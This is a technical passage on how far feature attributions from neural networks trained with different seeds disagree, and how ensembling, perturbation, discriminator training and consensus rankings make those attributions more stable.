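Changes of sign are more serious than changes of rank, because they turn a reason for a prediction into a reason against it. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) trained models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Each model's explanation was its average attribution over 200 patients near the decision boundary. Among deep networks trained with different seeds, most explanations pointed in one direction, but a minority pointed in the opposite direction. Gradient-boosted trees, which are built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, gave essentially the same explanation for every seed.

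These reversals don't necessarily mean that the networks used the genes in opposite ways. The attributions explain the logit of one class, whereas the probabilities depend on the difference between the two logits. Suppose that raising the activity of a gene changes the logits of two networks like this:

| | Change in tumour logit | Change in normal logit | Change in difference |
|---|---|---|---|
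| Network A | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Network B | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The gene makes a tumour more probable by the same amount in both networks, but its attribution for the tumour logit is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Bensmail notes that the neural network's attributions for the score and for the probability can disagree in sign. This can't happen with boosted trees, because their score and probability always rise and fall together. Some or all of the contrast between the two kinds of model may therefore come from the choice of which quantity to explain. Computing attributions for the difference between the logits would avoid the problem.

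An average can also hide reversals. If 90% of the explanations point in one direction and 10% in the opposite direction, the average cosine similarity between two explanations is about 0.64 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The average could be the same if all the explanations differed moderately from one another. Bensmail therefore recommends looking at the whole distribution of similarities, including its minimum.

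Several explanations can fit the data even when each is stable across seeds. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so a new seed can't change the result. But when Bensmail changed the strength of the penalty, the top 50 genes changed too. The average explanations for the strongest and weakest penalties shared about 34 of their top 50 genes, although strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Bensmail also repeated a published search for biomarkers on 20 resamples of its patients. None of the 50 genes that averaging would have selected appeared in the top 50 of all 20 models. This disagreement remained when the explanations were all for the same patients.

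### Why correlated features and small datasets cause instability

Suppose two features are equal in every training example, such as the same income recorded in two columns. A linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then makes the same predictions for any weights with the same sum. With a sum of 1, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0, or 2 and −1. All three pairs fit the data equally well, but they give very different explanations.

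The random starting weights determine how gradient descent divides the total weight between the two features. Because the features are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and their sum must reach 1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8, and the second feature looks four times as important as the first.

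The same argument applies to each unit in the first layer of a plain neural network. The difference between its two weights stays at its random initial value, whatever the order of the batches. This may be one reason initial weights mattered more than batch order in the tabular experiments of Apicella and colleagues. Weight decay gradually removes such differences, but the experiments used only a little. With the settings for spoken letters, it would have reduced a difference by only about 2% over all of training, even with the smallest batches.

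Real features are rarely identical, so the data usually contain some information about the difference between their weights. For a linear model with squared error and two standardised features whose correlation is $r$, gradient descent learns this difference at (1 − r)/(1 + r) times the rate at which it learns the sum of the weights, which is 39 times slower when the correlation is 0.95. Training may therefore end long before the effect of the initial weights has disappeared.

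Small datasets add a second problem, because a different sample of examples gives different weights even if training always finds the best solution. In ordinary linear regression with two standardised features, $n$ examples and noise of variance σ², the variance of each weight is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(w_1) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-r^2)}$$

When features have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their estimated weights is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so it takes about ten times as many examples to estimate the weights equally well. Apicella and colleagues cite an experiment by Poiret and colleagues in which explanations became more consistent across equally good models as the amount of training data increased. But more data can't help when features are exact duplicates. A later section covers a proof that correlated features cannot be ranked stably.

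### Comparing the studies

Dataset size doesn't explain all the differences in Black and colleagues' results. Warfarin has fewer examples than Seizure, but its explanations are far more stable. The two datasets with unstable explanations are also the only tabular ones for which the networks had three hidden layers. Each Seizure example consists of 178 successive measurements of brain activity, and neighbouring measurements in such recordings tend to be strongly correlated. Depth, correlation and dataset size could each contribute, and the experiment didn't vary them separately.

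Two of the studies use German Credit, but their figures aren't comparable. Black and colleagues turned its 20 attributes into 61 columns, with a separate column for each category of an attribute such as the applicant's savings status. Each applicant belongs to one category, so the columns of an attribute always sum to one. A network can therefore add the same amount to all their weights and subtract it from its constant term, which changes the gradients but not the predictions. Hwang and colleagues avoided this by giving each attribute a single SHAP value. The encoding can't fully account for the instability that Black and colleagues found, since they encoded Adult in the same way and its explanations were stable.

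The amount of change found can depend as much on the similarity measure as on the data. Hwang and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between two lists of SHAP values. By that measure, almost no pair of runs with 100 background rows differed by more than a randomised reference. This includes the runs on Give Me Some Credit, where the top-3 features changed in 49% of pairs. The two measures can give different results because features with nearly equal contributions swap places after tiny changes. If four features contribute 0.051, 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048, adding 0.002 to the last one puts it in the top three. A person who receives only the three main reasons for a decision would then see a different explanation, while someone who sees all the values would notice that the four features matter about equally.

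## How far does averaging over networks stabilise explanations?

Averaging several networks makes explanations more repeatable because some of the differences between training runs cancel out. On one credit dataset, the chance that an applicant's five main reasons stayed the same after switching models rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for averages of 20. On other datasets, the chance stayed low even after averaging. The gain depends on how much the single networks' explanations have in common and on how strictly researchers define agreement.

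### Why the explanation of an average is an average of explanations

As the first section mentioned, gradients, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are linear. With $f_1, \dots, f_M$ as the members' outputs and $\phi_i(f)$ as the attribution of feature $i$ for an output $f$, this means that

$$\phi_i\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} f_m\Bigr) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \phi_i(f_m)$$

The gradient of an averaged network is the average of its members' gradients, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The same holds for integrated gradients because the path from the baseline to the input is the same for every member. It also holds for Shapley values, which are weighted sums of expected outputs, because the averaged network's expected output is the average of the members' expected outputs. When a program estimates SHAP values by sampling, the equality holds exactly only if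 every member uses the same background rows and the same subsets of features.

The two credit networks from the first section show what averaging does to an explanation:

| Feature | Network A | Network B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Debt | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Years in job | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.175 |
| Missed payments | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| Account age | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

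Debt and missed payments count against the applicant in both networks, and they remain the two main reasons after averaging. Income is among the top three features in each network, but with opposite signs, so it ranks last in the average. The averaged attributions sum to −1.425, which is exactly the difference between the averaged score and the average applicant's score of 1.00.

The equation fails when the ensemble's output isn't an average of the member outputs being attributed, and a majority vote is the clearest case. A slightly higher income usually changes no member's vote, so the gradient of the vote is zero almost everywhere and saliency gives no explanation. A vote still has Shapley values, since computing them requires only outputs, but they aren't the average of the members' Shapley values.

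Probabilities computed from averaged logits are another exception. Suppose that two networks have logit differences of 0 and 4, and that increasing a feature by one unit raises the first difference by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The average logit difference doesn't change, so neither does the probability computed from it. But a probability $p$ changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ per unit of logit difference, which is 0.25 for the first network and 0.018 for the second. The average of the two networks' probability gradients is therefore (0.25 − 0.018)/2, or 0.116. Averaging attributions for probabilities thus explains an ensemble that averages probabilities, where a very confident network has little influence on the gradient.

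Grad-CAM fails because its last step clips negative values to zero. If one network's weighted maps sum to +2 at some position and another's to −2, averaging before clipping gives 0, while clipping before averaging gives 1. Taking absolute values causes the same problem. For income in the table above, the average of the absolute attributions is 0.45, but the absolute value of the average is 0.05.

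### How much agreement to expect

A simple model predicts how much averaging helps. Suppose each network's attributions for an input are scaled to have variance 1 across features, and consist of a part that all networks share and a part specific to that network. If two networks' attributions have a correlation of $r$, the shared part has variance $r$ and the specific part has variance $1 - r$.

If the specific parts are independent, the earlier variance formula for averaged predictions applies here too, and an average of M networks has a variance of $r + (1-r)/M$. Two ensembles with no members in common have a covariance of $r$, so their correlation is

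$$\rho_M = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/M} = \frac{Mr}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

Psychologists use this equation, the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions. The following table applies it to the average correlations that Black and colleagues measured between single networks with different seeds. Only the first column of numbers contains measurements.

| Dataset | One network (measured) | 5 networks | 10 networks | 20 networks | Networks needed for 0.90 |
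|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 27 |
| Seizure | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 20 |
| Warfarin | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 4 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 3 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 |

The calculation applies to ordinary correlations, whereas these are rank correlations, although the two were close on German Credit (0.25 and 0.28). It also assumes that every input has the same $r$. If $r$ were 0 for half of the applicants and 0.5 for the rest, the average would still be 0.25, but with 20 networks the two groups would reach 0 and 0.95, which average only 0.48 instead of 0.87. Averaging can't make explanations agree if they are close to arbitrary, because they have no shared part to recover.

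The independence assumption is realistic for networks that differ only in their seed, but the bank in the running example may also retrain on new records. The members of its old ensemble then share a training set that the members of the new ensemble don't. Let $w$ be the correlation between two networks in the same ensemble and $b$ the correlation between networks from different ensembles. The same derivation gives

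$$\rho_M = \frac{b}{w + (1-w)/M}$$

which never exceeds $b/w$. With $w$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 0.4, for example, the correlation rises from 0.40 for single networks to 0.67 for five and 0.76 for 20, and its limit is 0.80. An ensemble averages out only the kinds of variation that its members sample. Making it larger doesn't help with changes that affect all its members at once.

### What happened in the experiments of Black and colleagues

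Black and colleagues measured the effect on saliency with ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 networks. Their ensembles predict by majority vote, which has no useful gradient, so they averaged the members' gradients for the class with the most votes. The result describes the members' average score for that class, which isn't quite the same as describing the vote. In the earlier loan example, where default probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 gave a vote for default, this method would explain "default" even though the average probability favours repayment.

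Similarity between ensembles rose with their size, whether the networks had different seeds or were trained with one example missing. According to the paper, simple ensembling doubled the agreement of attributions on average, as measured by its "key metrics". The idealised formula gives a comparable figure for 20 networks, predicting that the rank correlation grows by a factor of 2.0 on average over the five tabular datasets. The predicted factor is 3.5 on German Credit but only 1.2 on Adult, where the correlation starts close to 1. The comparison is loose, because the paper's average may cover other measures and ensemble sizes.

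Black and colleagues call the rise linear in the number of networks, which doesn't fit the formula. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a straight line that starts at 0.25 and ends at 20 networks can gain at most 0.04 per network. On German Credit, that line would reach no more than 0.41 with five networks, where the formula predicts 0.63. They plot the ensembles' results but don't tabulate them. "Linear" is probably a loose description of a steady increase, and the twentieth network is unlikely to help as much as the second.

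Ensembling made explanations more stable but barely improved accuracy. When the networks differed only in which training example was left out, the accuracy of ensembles of 20 was within 0.3 percentage points of that of single networks on all seven datasets. A team that measures only accuracy could therefore miss that ensembling makes explanations much more repeatable.

### A thousand networks for each of five datasets

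Ley and colleagues used a stricter measure and a larger pool of networks. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 networks with three hidden layers, changing only the initial weights. They kept the order of the training data fixed and left out weight decay and dropout, to make the explanations vary as much as possible. For ensembles of up to 20 networks, they drew 50 with no members in common and compared all 1,225 pairs. Their three attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input), and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks).

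The main measure was signed-set agreement on the top five features. Plain ensembles improved it in every case, but agreement between single networks varied widely. For gradients on Give Me Some Credit, median agreement was 50% for single networks and 95% for ensembles of 20. On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loans, it was 0% for single networks, and ensembles needed 12 members to reach about 40%. On Adult, ensembles needed 20 members to pass 60%.

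Part of the reason for these low figures is that all five features and their signs must match at once. If each of five features matched independently with a probability of 0.90, all five would match in only 59% of cases. The measure also punishes near-ties. Suppose that one feature is slightly more important than another on average over all seeds, and let $g$ be this gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap between single networks. If the variation is bell-shaped, an ensemble of M networks ranks the two features in the right order with probability

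$$q = \Phi(g\sqrt{M})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two ensembles then rank the features in opposite orders with probability $2q(1-q)$:

| Gap $g$ | One network | 5 networks | 20 networks | Networks needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 23% | 3% | 16 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 48% | 44% | about 380 |

If the fifth and sixth most important features are that close, the top-five set will keep changing with any ensemble of practical size. If they're exactly tied, no number of networks will make their order stable. The same calculation applies to the sign of a feature whose average attribution is close to zero. Swaps between such closely ranked features barely change a correlation over all features, so an ensemble can look stable by correlation but unstable by signed-set agreement.

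### Getting more out of each trained network

Plain ensembles need many training runs, so Ley and colleagues looked for ways to average over more networks with less computation. They tested two methods and a combination of both.

Weight perturbation works with one trained network at a time. The program copies the network 50 or 100 times, adds random noise from a bell curve to the first layer's weights or biases in each copy, and averages the copies' outputs. (A bias is the constant that each unit adds to its weighted inputs.) On HELOC, averaging 20 noisy copies of one network raised sign agreement on the top five features from about 0.62 to 0.74, while accuracy stayed roughly constant. Adding noise to later layers mostly brought no improvement.

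Gradients can vary a lot while predictions hardly change, so this result is compatible with the finding by Fort and colleagues that networks sampled around one solution make nearly the same predictions. The networks in this experiment use units whose output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. The gradient of such a network jumps whenever an input crosses one of the thresholds. Noise in the first layer moves the thresholds, so averaging over the copies smooths out the jumps. The average doesn't show what a network trained from another seed would have learned.

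The first layer also connects this method to SmoothGrad. If the layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, shifting the input by δ gives

$$W(x + \delta) + b = Wx + (b + W\delta)$$

so the gradient at a shifted input equals the gradient at the original input after a change of $W\delta$ in the biases. SmoothGrad is therefore equivalent to a special kind of bias noise. The difference is that SmoothGrad smooths only the explanation and leaves the predictions alone, whereas weight perturbation changes the model as well. Using SmoothGrad raised median agreement for plain ensembles of 20 on Adult from 60% to 70%. The combined method reached about 90% with either plain gradients or SmoothGrad, so smoothing the input as well added little.

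Mode connectivity averages over networks on a curved, low-loss path between two trained ones, like the paths that Fort and colleagues followed. Ley and colleagues use the curve

$$w(t) = (1-t)^2\,w_A + t^2\,w_B + 2t(1-t)\,w_C$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the two networks, $w_C$ is a third set of weights that bends the path, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. For each batch, the program picks a random $t$, computes the loss of the network at that point on the curve, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After training, every point on the curve is a usable network, and the ensemble averages the outputs of several of them. Bending a path between two finished networks would require extra training, so the researchers trained the endpoints and the path together from the start. They report that this takes the same effort as training two networks separately, and that the endpoints came out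 close to the weights of separately trained networks.

The combined method picks points along such curves and perturbs each of them. On HELOC, it reached about 40% signed-set agreement with two trained networks, while a plain ensemble needed 12. On Adult, it passed 60% with four networks instead of 20. The next table compares the average signed-set agreement on the top five features for ensembles of four trained networks.

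| Dataset (input columns) | SmoothGrad: single network | Four, plain | Four, combined | DeepSHAP: single network | Four, plain | Four, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Adult (6) | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| HELOC (23) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| German Credit (70) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
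| Default Credit (90) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Stability differed greatly between people, which the averages don't show. For the combined method on HELOC with SmoothGrad, the standard deviation was 0.25, so only some applicants could rely on getting the same five reasons.

This approach saves computation only during training. Four networks with 50 to 100 noisy copies each require 200 to 400 network evaluations per applicant, whereas a plain ensemble of 20 requires 20. The extra computation matters little for small networks on tabular data but would be substantial for large image classifiers. Ley and colleagues list the computation needed to run so many networks as a problem for future work.

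### Where the gains are small or misleading

German Credit had some of the poorest results. With SmoothGrad, two ensembles of four plain networks agreed on average on 3.5 of their top five features and those features' signs, up from 2.5 for two single networks. But all five matched in only 9% of comparisons, or 17% with the combined method. When Ley and colleagues required the signs of all 70 features to match, agreement was 0.00 for every method. That test is very demanding, because if each sign matched independently 95% of the time, all 70 would match only 3% of the time.

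Mode connectivity even made DeepSHAP explanations less stable on German Credit. Signed-set agreement fell to 0.22, from 0.27 for the plain ensemble. Weight perturbation alone raised it to 0.32, while the combined method only matched the plain ensemble at 0.27. The best technique therefore depends on the dataset and the attribution method, and a team would have to test the options on its own data.

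The networks overfitted German Credit, which has only 799 training rows in this experiment. Their accuracy was 93% on the training data and 73% on new applicants, a much larger gap than on any other dataset. But overfitting can't explain the low agreement on Default Credit, which has 24,000 training rows and no such gap. Both datasets have a large number of columns, many of them created by giving each category of an attribute its own column. As described in the previous section, a network's gradients can change under this encoding without changing its predictions. The encoding may also explain why DeepSHAP did so much better than SmoothGrad on Default Credit. A gradient gives a score to every category, including those an applicant doesn't belong to, while DeepSHAP gives a score close to zero to a column whose value is close to that of the background applicants.

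When Ley and colleagues varied the amount of noise in weight perturbation, they found that more noise could keep making explanations more similar even after accuracy had started to fall. In the extreme case, a network that ignores its input has a gradient of zero for every person, so its explanations are perfectly stable but useless. Choosing the noise level by stability alone would push the ensemble towards such a network. The researchers therefore chose the level that gave the most similar explanations without lowering test accuracy by more than 1%. Under this limit, their ensembles were about as accurate as plain ones in most cases and up to 1% more accurate in some. They tuned the noise on people from the same test set they used for the final comparison, which may make the results for weight perturbation slightly too favourable.

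### Averaging over a single training run

If the stages of one training run vary enough, they can replace many separately trained networks. Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, tested this idea on two image datasets, training five networks from different initial weights on MNIST (handwritten digits) and five on CIFAR-10. For each network, they averaged the absolute importance of every pixel over a sample of test images. This gives one list of pixel importances for the whole network rather than an explanation of a single prediction. They then compared the list from the network's best epoch (one pass through the training data) with the average of the lists from all its epochs.

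On MNIST, averaging over epochs clearly increased the correlation between networks with different initial weights, for gradients and for two other attribution methods. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was small. This may be because all epochs of one run start from the same initial weights, which could make their importance scores much more similar to each other than to those of another run. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.9 within runs and 0.3 between them. By the formula for members with a shared history, averaging 20 epochs would then raise the correlation between runs only from 0.30 to 0.33, while averaging 20 separate networks would raise it to 0.90. In the comparison by Fort and colleagues, predictions also differed much less between stages of one run than between seeds.

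Gyawali and colleagues then used averaged importance scores to select the features truly related to the outcome. They used knockoffs, artificial copies that have the same correlations as the real features but carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. The procedure keeps a feature only if its importance exceeds its copy's by a threshold, chosen here to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 20%. Power is the share of the truly relevant features that the procedure finds.

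In simulations with 500 features, 25 of them relevant, the researchers saved the importance scores at every epoch for 300 combinations of network depth and penalty. At one signal strength, the network with the lowest validation loss had a power of 0.527. Averaging the scores of the 500 networks with the lowest loss increased this to 0.559, and averaging 500 networks sampled according to how much their scores stood out from the rest increased it to 0.600. The most powerful single network reached 0.615, but nobody could identify it without already knowing which features were relevant.

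Averaging over all the trained networks can reduce the number of features selected. On a dataset of 7,596 protein measurements for detecting Alzheimer's disease, the best single network selected 46 features, the average over all networks selected only 8, and the average over 100 good networks selected 60. Gyawali and colleagues attribute the drop to the many poor networks from the training runs. Plain averages of predictions had the same weakness when an ensemble included unfinished networks. Nobody knows which proteins are truly relevant, so the larger number is evidence of greater power only if the limit on false discoveries held.

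The study reports power and stability for the ensembles but not accuracy, because it never combines the networks' predictions. Its averaged scores also don't explain any combined model, because they are averages of absolute attributions. As the income example showed, such an average can be large for a feature that has almost no effect on the averaged output.

### Training members to give similar explanations

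The methods so far leave the members' differences alone and average them out. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, try to remove the differences during training. Their ensemble has ten members with different seeds or data orders, plus a small network called the discriminator, which receives a SHAP explanation and has to guess which member it came from. The members train to predict the right label and also to make the discriminator fail:

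$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \Bigl[\mathrm{CE}\bigl(m_i(x), y\bigr) - \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(D(E_i(x)), i\bigr)\Bigr]$$

CE is the log loss, $m_i(x)$ is the prediction of member $i$, $y$ is the true label, $E_i(x)$ is the member's explanation, and $D$ is the discriminator's guess. The constant β, set to 0.1, determines how much the explanations matter. The discriminator and the members train in alternate epochs. After training, the ensemble averages the members' outputs as usual.

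The researchers use a similar test, measuring consistency by how hard it is for a classifier to tell two models apart by their explanations. The table gives their results on six tasks. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the regression task, which uses R² (the share of variance explained), and the mortality task, which uses AUROC × 100.

| Task | Consistency, single networks | Consistency, trained ensemble | Score, single networks | Score, ordinary ensemble | Score, trained ensemble |
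|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.12 | 0.45 | 91.8 | 74.8 | 87.4 |
| Diabetes marker, classification | 0.59 | 0.94 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 72.3 |
| Diabetes marker, regression | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Type of DNA | 0.34 | 0.56 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 97.9 |
| Biological kingdom | 0.22 | 0.29 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| Intensive-care mortality | 0.02 | 0.10 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 77.3 |

The headline improvement of 315% was on the mortality task, where consistency rose from 0.024 to 0.101. The relative gain was large because the starting value was so low, and the explanations were still less consistent than those of single networks on any other task. Diabetes classification improved by 60%, but its absolute gain of 0.35 was much larger.

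That improvement coincided with the largest loss of accuracy. Watson and colleagues describe performance as always within 10% of the single networks, but on this task it fell from 83.1% to 72.3%, a loss of 10.8 percentage points, or 13% of the original value. They also mention that the members can defeat the discriminator by giving every feature the same importance, which requires them to output the same class for every input. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the members moved towards this shortcut, but such a drop may be a sign of it when training directly rewards similar explanations.

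It's also unclear how much the discriminator adds to ordinary averaging, because the main comparison is with single networks. The ordinary ensembles would be a doubtful baseline anyway. On the breast cancer data they were only 74.8% accurate, while single networks of the same design reached 91.8%. Averaging ten such networks should not normally lose 17 points, so something probably went wrong in their training.

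Experiments with averaged weights come closest to testing the discriminator itself. Watson and colleagues averaged the weights of each member's last ten saved versions, then averaged the results over the ten members to get one network. They did this for ordinary and discriminator-trained ensembles on five tasks, and the discriminator-trained version was more consistent on all five. On diabetes classification, for example, consistency was 0.89 with the discriminator and 0.55 without it.

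Those experiments also tested whether averaging weights stabilises explanations as averaging outputs does, with mixed results. Compared with averaging the outputs of the discriminator-trained members, the two-step average of weights was more consistent on four of the six tasks and less consistent on two. Skipping the first step and averaging only the members' final weights was much riskier. Consistency rose from 0.60 to 0.84 on diabetes regression but fell from 0.94 to 0.04 on diabetes classification. Such a fall is plausible when members start from different seeds, because their hidden units need not correspond. The comparison lists no accuracies for the weight-averaged networks, so they may have been poor models even where their explanations became more consistent.

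## How should several attributions be merged into one?

Suppose one network gives income an attribution of +0.4 for some applicant and another gives it −0.4. Their signed mean is 0, but their mean absolute value is 0.4. The signed mean is the attribution for the networks' average output, in which the two effects of income cancel. The mean absolute value measures how strongly a typical network depends on income. A bank that uses the averaged output should therefore report the signed mean, while an analyst studying which features such networks rely on needs the mean absolute value. Reporting both would reveal the conflict, because the two means have the same size only when all the networks agree on the sign.

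### Means, medians and votes

Attributions from different networks may be on different scales. Normalisation puts them on one scale before merging, for example by dividing each network's attributions by the sum of their absolute values. The next table shows the importance of three features in three networks after this step.

| Feature | Network A | Network B | Network C | Mean | Median | Borda points |
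|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

The mean puts missed payments first because network C depends on them so heavily. The median and the Borda count both put debt first. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a feature one point, in each network, for every feature ranked below it. Debt gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points and missed payments get 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The Borda count ignores the size of the gaps between features, so debt's narrow lead in two networks outweighs the wide lead of missed payments in network C.

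Normalising isn't always right. If network A's original attributions were ten times as large as in the table, the mean without normalisation would put debt first, at 1.73 against 1.67 for missed payments. For an ensemble that averages logits, the unnormalised mean is the correct explanation, because network A dominates the average. Normalised attributions also no longer add up to the difference in output.

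The median protects against failed training runs. One bad network can shift a mean by any amount, but it hardly moves the median of 25 networks. When variation is bell-shaped, however, the median is less precise than the mean. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) calculate in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it then needs 57% more models for the same stability, or about 40 instead of 25. Dropping the highest and lowest 5% of values before averaging needs only 0.8% more models than the mean. If extreme values are common, the median can be more precise than the mean.

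### Keeping only what all networks agree on

All three networks in the table place debt and missed payments above income, but they disagree about whether debt or missed payments matters more. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial order*, propose reporting only the unanimous statements. Feature $i$ then ranks below feature $j$ only if

$$|\phi_i(f_m)| < |\phi_j(f_m)| \quad \text{for every network } m$$

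The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave pairs undecided. Here it ranks debt and missed payments above income but doesn't order those two relative to each other. Laberge and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each attribution estimated by sampling. They count a network as supporting a statement only if the intervals of the two features being compared don't overlap, so sampling noise mostly removes statements instead of creating false ones.

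A requirement weaker than unanimity, such as a two-thirds majority, can produce contradictions. Suppose three networks rank three features in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two networks then put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Comparisons on which all the networks agree can't form such a cycle. Adding a network can end the agreement on a comparison but can't produce unanimous agreement on the reverse, whereas it can reverse the order of two features' mean attributions.

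Laberge and colleagues tested the method on two regression tasks. They trained plain networks that differed in initial weights and batch order, and kept those that predicted better than a random forest. The first task was predicting house prices from 20 features, which form 190 pairs. For the most expensive house in the test set, the mean of the integrated gradients ordered all 190 pairs, but only 34 pairs had the same order in all 1,115 networks. First-floor area ranked first in every network, although its attribution varied more than any other feature's. The lack of a second floor ranked third by the mean, with an average effect of −$17,324, but no feature ranked below it in every network.

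The second task was predicting bicycle rentals. The researchers explained an unusually quiet morning rush hour with SHAP values from 988 networks, which agreed on 4 of the 21 pairs. Humidity had the largest average attribution, at −101 rentals. This already looked doubtful, because the humidity was very low and dry air should encourage cycling. No unanimous statement included humidity.

Laberge and colleagues conclude that a mean produces many untrustworthy orderings that the individual networks do not support. But their standard is very strict, since a statement is removed if even one network in a thousand contradicts it. Suppose the average gap between two features is twice the standard deviation of that gap across networks. If the gap is normally distributed, about 2.3% of networks reverse the order, or 25 out of 1,115. The consensus then leaves the pair undecided, even though two averages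 of 20 networks each would almost never disagree about it. The criticism also matters less for a bank that uses the networks' averaged output, which the signed mean explains exactly, than for one that uses the mean to explain a single network.

When a few networks all agree, that is also only weak evidence that many would. A single house-price network gave about 145 orderings that disappeared once the whole pool was included. It took up to 128 networks to reduce the number of pairs that differed from the final result to fewer than 30 of the 190.

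A signed mean can contradict a statement on which all the networks agree, although it didn't in either example. Suppose income has attributions of +0.4 and −0.4 in two networks, and account age has +0.1 in both. Both networks rank income higher by absolute value, but the means are 0 for income and 0.1 for account age, which reverses the order. Laberge and colleagues prove that this can't happen if each feature's attribution has the same sign in every network. It also can't happen with the mean of absolute values.

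### Why no ranking can match every model

Leaving pairs undecided in a partial order is a precaution, but Caraker and colleagues argue that correlated features make it unavoidable. Their work is a preprint by three independent researchers, and its central argument is short enough to check by hand.

They consider three requirements for a ranking of features. It is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure can produce. It is complete if it decides every pair. Now suppose that $j$ has the larger attribution in model $f$, and $k$ has the larger attribution in an equally good model $f'$. No ranking can then meet all three requirements:

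1. A complete ranking must put one of the features first. Say it is $j$.
2. A stable ranking then puts $j$ first for $f'$ too.
3. A ranking that is faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction. (If step 1 puts $k$ first, the same contradiction arises with $f$.)

The proof does not depend on any property of SHAP or on the type of model. Correlation matters only because it makes opposite orderings likely. In the earlier example, where two columns record the same income, swapping the columns' weights gives a model with the same predictions but swapped attributions. If training treats the columns alike, each order occurs in half of all runs, so any fixed order is wrong for half of the models.

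For two features to change places often in the importance ranking between seeds, they must be about equally important as well as correlated, although the preprint's summary suggests that correlation alone is enough. In boosted-tree models of breast tumours, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons between seeds. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places in only 2%. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, three pairs with correlations between 0.50 and 0.86 were all stable.

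Unstable pairs are still common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one correlated pair had the less common order in more than 10% of the models. They also simulated a lender whose data included five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given for rejection would have depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

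They remedy this by giving up completeness and allowing ties between features. They average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over independently trained models. Even interchangeable features have slightly different averages in any finite ensemble, so they use a statistical test to identify ties. They divide the average gap between two features by its standard error and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

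One of their simulations compares this remedy with alternatives on groups of correlated features. The order of two features flipped in 16%–19% of cases for single models and in 3%–4% for averages of 25 models. Recomputing SHAP on resampled data for one model did not help. Declining to rank features with overlapping confidence intervals reduced flips to 0.2%–3.1%, but left almost half of the pairs unranked.

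The procedure changes only the explanation. The bank would still use one model, which might depend almost entirely on income while the consensus shows a tie between income and debt. The consensus then describes what models trained this way have in common, but not why this particular model rejected the applicant. For debugging, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing the consensus next to the single model's values, with a warning that those values are unstable.

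### How many models does the average need?

The previous section gave the chance that an average of M models ranks two features correctly as $\Phi(g\sqrt{M})$. The ratio $g$ is $d/s$, where $d$ is the expected gap between the features' attributions and $s$ is the standard deviation of that gap from one trained model to the next. For the chance of a wrong order to be at most 5%, $d\sqrt{M}/s$ must be at least 1.645. Squaring both sides gives the rule

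$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

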